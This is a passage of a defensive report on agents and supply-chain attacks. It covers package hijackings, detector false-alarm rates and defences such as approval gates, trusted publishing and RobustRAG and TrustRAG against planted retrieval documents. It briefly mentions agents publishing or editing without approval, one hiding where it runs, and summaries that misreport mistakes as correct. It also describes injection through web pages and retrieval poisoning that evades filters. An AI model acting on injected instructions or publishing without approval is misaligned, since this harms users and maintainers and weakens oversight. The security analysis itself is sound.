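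Human reviewers are short of time. Chen and colleagues cite GitHub figures showing that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for handing review to agents, but acknowledges that a model may silently approve code that a person would have questioned.

### Checking text

A Wikipedia patroller can see each edit next to the text it replaced. This comparison is enough to spot an obscenity, but not to check a claim that an inspector found cracks in a bridge.

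AI-text detectors estimate whether AI wrote a passage, not whether it is true, so they may flag an agent's accurate summary and miss a hoax written by a person. They are more useful for choosing which passages to check by hand, which is how Wiki Education used them.

Software can easily check that a cited source exists, but that would catch few of the bad citations Wiki Education found. Someone has to read the sources to find the rest, and to find slanted summaries.

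### Why malware is easier to find

Malware that steals passwords has to read them and send them somewhere, which a charting package doesn't need to do. It also runs on many computers at once, and some of their owners will notice. In March 2026, 13 users reported the malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

A logic error has no visible effect until someone runs the code on a case it gets wrong, and even then it may look like an ordinary bug. Readers who believe a slanted sentence in an encyclopaedia have no reason to complain. Looking for odd wording doesn't help much, and filters that tried this failed in Zhang and colleagues' study of research agents.

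Published detection times therefore come mostly from conspicuous attacks. They also leave out every attack that nobody has found.

### One bad edit in a thousand

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when bad content is rare. If 100 of 100,000 edits are bad, a detector that catches 90% of the bad edits and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones will flag 90 bad edits and 1,998 good ones.

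| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good edits | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Of the 100,000 edits, 100 are bad. The detector raises about 2,090 flags, but only 90 of them, or 4.3%, are right. At three minutes per flag, volunteers would spend more than 100 hours checking flags to find those 90 edits, and they would miss the other ten. If only 10 edits were bad, the detector would raise almost as many flags, but only nine would be right.

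Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 190 flags, nearly half of them correct. Montaruli and colleagues tuned their detector to about that rate and ran it on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. On average, it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms a day, which a maintainer could check in a few minutes.

Running the 2,088 flagged edits through a second detector can also remove false flags. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, about 121 edits stay flagged, 81 of them correctly, but it misses nine edits that the first detector caught. If the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes, the second helps little.

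PyPI began a malware-scanning trial in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false alarms. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) puts the false alarm rate of current PyPI detectors at 15% to 30% and warns that overwhelmed analysts turn their tools off.

Wyss and colleagues' results are less encouraging at the scale of a whole registry. At a false alarm rate of 8 in 2,000, npm's 674,300 monthly updates would produce about 2,700 false alarms. The researchers put the average cost at $0.25 per update with GPT-4-Turbo, which would be about $169,000 a month for all of npm, though GPT-4o cost half as much per unit of text. Prices and models have changed since then.

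### Microsoft's agent-framework

Two package hijackings from 2026 show more clearly how detection works in practice. Neither attack is known to be the work of an AI agent, so they are evidence only about the defences.

On 17 November 2026, someone used the project's own PyPI account to publish a malicious version of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. That version added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could steal passwords and keys even if nobody used the framework. The framework kept working normally.

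PyPI quarantined the malicious version 1.26.1 of Microsoft's Agent Framework package after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Two minutes later the attacker published 1.26.2, which stayed up for about eight minutes. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* credits the security companies StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket with catching the malicious versions. The attacker had made the second one harder to spot, but by then people were presumably watching the package.

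TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's average of 287 an hour. That estimate covers only the first 31 minutes. At the same rate, the full 39 minutes would give about 187. Neither figure is a count of victims, because the public download figures cover every version of the package, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*.

The first quarantine removed the malicious version, but the attacker could still publish. Help Net Security found no explanation of how the attacker had gained that ability. Microsoft made some of its repositories private while it investigated, according to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026). ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that at the end of November the company still couldn't say when the agent-framework repository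 would reopen.

### Axios

Axios, which programs use to send requests over the web, is one of the most popular packages on npm. In March 2026, attackers took over a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions. They added a dependency that installed malware and left the Axios code unchanged.

*How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) describes a tool that Desimone built at Elastic, a company that sells security software. The tool watches the 15,000 most downloaded packages on npm and PyPI. When a new version appears, it downloads that version and the previous one without running either, lists the differences and asks a language model whether they are malicious. It flagged Axios three days after he built it.

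The tool had raised no false alarms by then, which Desimone found strange. He had told the model to report only attacks it was highly confident about, and had developed the instructions using one earlier attack on a package called telnyx. He admits that the tool may be too closely fitted to that example. He ran it on his laptop with a fast, cheap model, and says only that the cost was low.

When Desimone tried to report this to npm, his email to its security address bounced and its reporting page returned an error, so he posted on X and opened an issue on Axios's repository. The project removed the versions fairly quickly. Elastic's security software had already detected trouble on a computer that had installed Axios, but staff didn't know the cause until Desimone's tool identified it.

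### The cost of delay

A malicious package can stay available for more than an hour after it is first reported. PyPI's *Incident Report* on LiteLLM and Telnyx (2026) says that the first report about LiteLLM arrived 79 minutes after the upload, and that PyPI quarantined the package 72 minutes later. In those 151 minutes, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or nearly 800 times a minute. Telnyx's malicious release stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes, even though reports from trusted researchers triggered its quarantine automatically.

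In May 2026, the security company Upwind detected a malicious version of another Microsoft package, durabletask, about 11 minutes after it appeared. The attacker uploaded two more within the next half-hour, and all three were still available when Upwind wrote its analysis.

The longer a compromised package stays available, the more users it reaches. The compromised Cline release was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours, an average of 500 an hour. If the downloads were evenly spread, removing the release after one hour would have prevented about 3,500 of them.

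A malicious package that is available only briefly can still do great damage if someone with access to valuable systems installs it. Hartman reports that a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor, was available for only about 18 minutes in May. It led to the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

### Finding the copies

Reverting a page or withdrawing a release stops the original source from distributing the bad content, but copies may remain in mirrors, which duplicate a registry, and in companies' caches. Whoever runs each mirror or cache has to delete its copy.

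Project owners can find malicious packages they have installed by checking their dependencies against a list of known malicious versions. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes extending malware warnings to eight package ecosystems using a shared database. This method works only for malware that someone has already identified.

Deleting the package doesn't undo what it did. Microsoft told people who had installed the malicious agent-framework versions to rebuild their systems and replace every password and key. Even this may not be enough. StepSecurity warned that replacing stored secrets doesn't cancel access tokens that a cloud service has already issued. The attacker may also return through the same account. Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, reports that on 5 June someone attacked durabletask's repository using the contributor account from the May attack.

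False text is harder to trace because people and agents reword it. After an editor removes the sentence about the bridge, the claim may survive in a translation, a local news story or another article. A search for the exact words will find only direct copies. A company can search its own documents for the wrong backup limit, but by then the salesperson has already sent "90 days" to a customer.

An agent may also have saved the claim in its memory as a brief note with no link to the article. If the operator logs which pages its agents open, it can find the agents that read the article before the revert and check what they wrote afterwards. Without such a log, the operator can either restore an earlier copy of the memory, which loses the good notes made since, or read every note.

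### Identifying who did it

Maintainers need to know who made a bad change so that they can check that contributor's other work. A registry's records usually identify an account, but a person, an automated job and an agent may share one. Both malicious versions of agent-framework came from the genuine publisher. If an agent publishes with its owner's token, the registry can't distinguish the agent's uploads from the owner's.

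When a commit credits both a person and a model, as in the PromptMink case, the credit doesn't show what each of them did. A line naming Claude as co-author might mean that Claude wrote the whole change or corrected one comment. Commit messages can also mislead, as when the attacker who returned to durabletask in June described the malicious commit as a routine code change.

Agents that don't declare themselves leave even less evidence. A detector may suggest that a model wrote a Wikipedia edit, but it can't show who ran the model or whether a person pasted in the text. Some agents, like the suspected agent HermeneuticMind, also hide where they are running.

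An agent's operator is in the best position to find out what the agent did. Elastic explains how to make the code editor Cursor record its agent's actions, so that investigators can tell whether a person typed a command or a model generated it. The operator has to set up this recording before the incident and be willing to share the records. Outsiders may have only indirect evidence, as the researchers who studied DSEWiki did until OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

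## What can platforms and agent operators do to prevent it?

Copies of bad content can remain after a clean-up, so it is best to stop the content before an agent publishes it or another agent uses it. Operators and platforms can limit what an agent writes or reads, or make it compare several sources before it accepts a claim.

### Narrow permissions

An agent that sorts bug reports needs to read them, add labels and post replies, but it doesn't need to run commands. If its operator allows only those three actions, a stranger who hides an instruction in a report may get it to post something silly but can't get it to install anything. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, similarly advises in its 2026 list of the main risks for agent applications that an agent should have no more freedom than its task requires.

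An operator also has to check what an agent's permissions let it change, directly or indirectly, including any files that a job with broader permissions will load later, as with Cline's shared cache. This is mostly one-off work for the operator. But narrow permissions don't prevent an agent from doing harm within its assigned task. An agent that maintains a wiki needs permission to edit it, and the same permission lets it add a falsified citation.

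Credentials should also expire quickly. If Bargury's reconstruction is right, the thief held Cline's publishing token for about two weeks before using it, so a one-hour token would have expired first. Short-lived credentials give less protection when malware is running inside the build system. The malware in Microsoft's agent-framework package requested new tokens from cloud services, although nobody has confirmed that it received any, according to Help Net Security.

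### Separate accounts and labels

If each agent has its own account, a platform can block the agent without locking out its owner, and can list everything the agent has changed. This takes the operator little effort, but it doesn't prevent the first bad edit. A dishonest operator can also open another account, so the platform would need to know which person is responsible for each agent.

Code platforms mostly rely on contributors to say when they have used an agent. Under the Linux kernel's guidance, contributors should name the tool in a line beginning "Assisted-by", and only a person may sign off on the change. If maintainers later learn that a model tends to add a particular flaw, they can search for that model's other contributions.

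Contributors have a reason to leave such labels off. In the study of infrastructure files, projects were less willing to merge an agent's change when the contributor disclosed the agent. A platform could add the label automatically when an agent connects through an official channel, but it couldn't label code that a person pastes in from a chatbot.

### Approval before publication

An operator can let an agent prepare a change and require a person to publish it. Under this rule, TomWikiAssist couldn't have saved articles without asking, and Claude Mythos 5 couldn't have put its package on PyPI. The rule also moves the first check from the volunteer who receives the change to the person who wanted it. Kong and colleagues cite Google's advice that agents should get human confirmation before risky actions.

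Human approval is hard to sustain when an agent makes many edits. If an agent makes 100 edits a day and each takes three minutes to check, its operator will spend five hours a day on approvals. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests also tend to stop reading them. Reid and colleagues raise the concern that oversight could become overloaded before people can intervene.

One compromise is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a package, and let the agent save drafts freely. The approver should see the actual change rather than the agent's summary, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will describe its mistake as correct. The approver may still miss a subtle error, such as an "or" that should have been "and".

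### Publishing from a verified build

A registry traditionally accepts a release from anyone who holds the right token. PyPI has offered an alternative called trusted publishing since 2023, and npm has since 2025. The maintainers tell the registry which repository and which automated job may publish their package. When that job runs, the code platform gives it a short-lived signed pass that identifies the repository and the job. The registry accepts the release only if the pass matches the maintainers' entry. The maintainers no longer have to store a publishing token that an attacker could steal.

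The build service can also sign a record of the build, called an attestation, which lists the repository, the exact commit and a fingerprint of the finished package. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A user's installer can recalculate the fingerprint and check the signature. If the fingerprint matches and the signature is valid, the user knows that the file came from that build of that commit.

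A valid record doesn't show that the code is safe. If a maintainer merges a backdoor, the build service will still sign the result. In the TanStack attack, the project's own release process published the malware, so a signed record of those releases would correctly name TanStack's repository.

After a compromised release, Cline began publishing from GitHub's build service. Plate, quoted by The Hacker News, says maintainers must also switch off publishing with ordinary tokens, because an attacker with an old token can otherwise bypass the new system. He also advises users to watch for packages that suddenly lack their usual attestations. Setting this up takes time from maintainers, many of whom are unpaid, while most of the benefit goes to the package's users.

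### Fixed versions and approved copies

Users can protect themselves from a bad release by pinning every dependency to an exact version. This works best when the project's dependency list also records each file's fingerprint, so that the installer rejects a file that someone has altered without changing its version number. The coding agents with the Plugin4Shell flaw didn't check their add-ons this way.

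An agent can undo this protection if it responds to a failed installation by updating the list. An operator can prevent this by having the agent use an install command such as npm ci, which stops with an error instead of changing any versions. However, packages held at a fixed version keep their flaws until someone updates them.

A company can also have its agents install packages only from an internal mirror, a private store of versions that its staff have approved. If an agent then invents a package name, the install fails, even if an attacker has registered that name on the public registry. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, recommends such a mirror in Help Net Security's report on agent-framework. He also recommends deleting each build environment after use and blocking outgoing connections to any address that isn't on an approved list. The agent-framework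 malware sent what it stole to an outside web service in a single request, which such a block would probably have stopped.

If staff approved a package with a hidden flaw, the mirror would keep supplying it even after the public registry had removed it. Someone also has to approve every package and update, which is easier for a bank than for a two-person project.

### A waiting period

Many malicious releases are available only briefly, so an installer can avoid them by ignoring anything published in the last day or week. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of Cline, Telnyx, LiteLLM and agent-framework, but not the Paperclip skills, which stayed up for weeks.

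Waiting also delays security fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a package, a user who waits a week for the corrected version is exposed for another week. An operator can exempt urgent fixes from the wait, but shouldn't rely on the release notes to identify them, because an attacker can call any release an urgent fix. It is safer to exempt a release only when a source other than the publisher, such as a public vulnerability database, has confirmed the flaw.

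Waiting a week before installing a new release works partly because other people install it sooner and report problems. Some warnings do come from users, as with LiteLLM. If everyone waited, nobody would be harmed on the first day, but users wouldn't discover the problem then either.

But scanners can detect malware before anyone installs it. Desimone's tool, for example, found the Axios attack without running the package. If everyone waited, detection would therefore depend more on scanners, which sometimes miss disguised malware, and on whoever pays for them. An attacker could also write malware that stays inactive until the usual wait is over. For routine updates, a wait of a few days still seems worthwhile, since few projects need a new feature on the day of its release.

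### A reader without permissions

Package controls don't protect an agent from instructions in a malicious web page. One defence is to divide the work between two models. The first reads the page but has no tools, so it can't send an email or run a command even if the page contains instructions to do so. It passes a summary to the second model, which has tools but never sees the page. Willison proposed a version of this design in 2023. Kong and colleagues similarly suggest extracting the key information from other agents' messages and removing anything that tries to control the recipient.

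When a model summarises a web page for an agent, the summary can repeat an instruction from the page, such as "to finish the installation, run this command". It is safer to have the model fill in a form with fixed fields. For example, if the agent needs a backup limit from a supplier's website and the model can return only a whole number of days, it can't pass on a command. The number can still be wrong, since 90 fits the field as well as 30 does. The operator also pays for an extra model call and loses any detail that doesn't fit the form.

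### RobustRAG

An agent that reads ten pages usually puts them all into one prompt, so a single false page can change the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which keeps the pages apart. In its simplest version, the model answers the question separately from each page, and outputs "I don't know" if the page doesn't help. Software then counts how many of the answers contain each keyword. A page that repeats its claim fifty times adds only one to the count. The software discards rare keywords and gives the rest to the model, without the pages, to write a final answer.

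For short questions, the software keeps a keyword if its count is at least

min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". Suppose ten pages mention a company's backup limit, and nine say 30 days while one says 90. The threshold is min(2, 3) = 2, so "30 days" stays and "90 days" goes. If two pages say 90, both figures stay, and the model has to choose between them without seeing the counts.

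Xiang and colleagues tested the method mainly with one bad page in ten, on models from 2023 or earlier. It cut the success rate of attacks, which had reached 90% or more, to at most 15%. For 26% to 38% of the short-answer questions, they could also prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the bad page contained. That guarantee disappeared when five of the ten pages were bad. The researchers consider this unavoidable because even a person couldn't find the right answer from the pages alone if the false ones outnumbered the useful ones.

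### TrustRAG

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tries to remove false documents before the model answers. The software converts each retrieved document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts the documents into two groups. Attackers who write several documents to support one false answer tend to make them very similar, so the software removes a group if its documents are suspiciously alike. It also measures how many words the documents in a group share, to avoid deleting a genuine document grouped with a single false one.

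In the second stage, the model writes out information about the question from its training. It compares this with the remaining documents, discards information that conflicts or doesn't help, and answers from either the documents or its training.

Kong and colleagues say TrustRAG removes documents that differ from the main group, but it does nearly the opposite. A filter that worked as they describe would remove the honest documents if most of the documents were false.

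Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on general-knowledge questions, using a small Llama model. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

| False share of retrieved documents | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 2% |

RobustRAG fails as false documents become the majority, but TrustRAG doesn't. It even gave the right answer 83% of the time when every document was false, probably because the model could answer 70% of the questions correctly without any documents. But a model would need documents to answer questions about one company's backup limit or the cracks in an obscure bridge. If most of the pages about the bridge repeat an error, TrustRAG may remove them but will have little to replace them with. If it keeps them,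 the model will have no basis for rejecting the error.

### Later attacks and improvements

TrustRAG's first stage also depends on false documents looking alike. Zhou and colleagues tried more varied ones, and the full method still held successful attacks to 9% or less. But Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, padded false medical documents with jumbled words until they were as long as genuine ones, and the share that the first stage missed rose from zero to 83%. They didn't test the second stage, which might have caught some of those. Even without the padding, the first stage removed about 24% of the honest documents across their four collections.

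Kumar and Sahaym also reviewed 21 published evaluations of such defences. In at least eight, the false documents contained the user's exact question, which made them easy to spot. A real attacker could leave the question out. Twelve evaluations didn't report how many legitimate documents the defence removed at its recommended setting, so an operator can't tell whether it filters well or deletes nearly everything.

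A method that looks for groups of false documents has difficulty detecting a single one. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) wrote short passages that present the correct answer as a misconception and give a false answer instead. They tested these single-document attacks against five defences, including RobustRAG and TrustRAG. The defences made the attacks succeed less often, but each let some through in at least some settings.

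*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improves on the search for groups. Its software retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and then deletes the most suspicious group, judged by its size, how similar its documents are and how closely they match the question. With five false documents planted per question, attacks succeeded on average 0.8% to 16.2% of the time, depending on the attack and the set of questions. But the software deletes only groups of three or more, so one or two false documents would stay.

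Combining defences helps less when they all depend on the same information. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that a layered system cut the success of a standard attack from 79% to 1%, but was less effective against attacks designed for it. The layers could fail together because they relied on the same retrieved documents, and three agents that all read one page have the same weakness. In one result, different models agreed almost perfectly while the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time.

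These defences also slow down the answer to every question, including questions nobody has attacked. Xiang and colleagues measured RobustRAG at 1.2 to 3.7 times the normal running time, while Zhou and colleagues measured it at 11 to 12 times and TrustRAG at about twice. The two RobustRAG figures probably differ because of how each team ran the model.

### Which proposals have evidence behind them?

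Kong and colleagues propose most of the measures in this section in some form, including access controls, isolated environments for running tools and human confirmation. They also suggest trust scores for sources and a second model to check the first one's plans. Their experiments are attacks, so they don't show how well any of these defences work. They give no separate list of defences against compromised agents that damage shared sites, and refer readers to their defences for communication between agents.

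RobustRAG and TrustRAG have at least been tested against planted documents. There is less evidence for trust scores. None of the defences Kumar and Sahaym surveyed keeps a score for each source with a clear way to update it from feedback. There seems to be no published trial of whether approval rules or separate accounts reduce the number of bad changes agents make to public projects. The support for those two measures comes from incidents they would probably have prevented.

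### Who pays

An agent's operator benefits from its work, so it seems fair that the operator should be responsible for checking it. When operators don't, the burden falls on volunteers, as it did on DSEWiki's operator. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the download tool curl, ended the project's cash rewards for reports of security flaws because it was receiving so many worthless ones, many of them written with AI. When agents submit code, maintainers have to read it in much the same way as they read those reports.

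In February 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from people they had already approved. This stops unwanted agents with almost no effort from maintainers, but it also shuts out newcomers, some of whom open-source projects need as future maintainers. Requiring approval also wouldn't stop someone like Jia Tan, who earned it before planting the backdoor in xz.

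An operator can also control only its own agents. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can set rules for every agent it runs, and companies that share a platform can agree on rules, but nobody has authority over all the agents on the open internet. A registry comes closest to having that authority, because everyone who publishes there has to follow its rules. In December 2025, npm cancelled its oldest type of publishing token, which never expired, for every project at once. Cline's stolen token still worked two months later because it was of a newer type that npm continued to accept.
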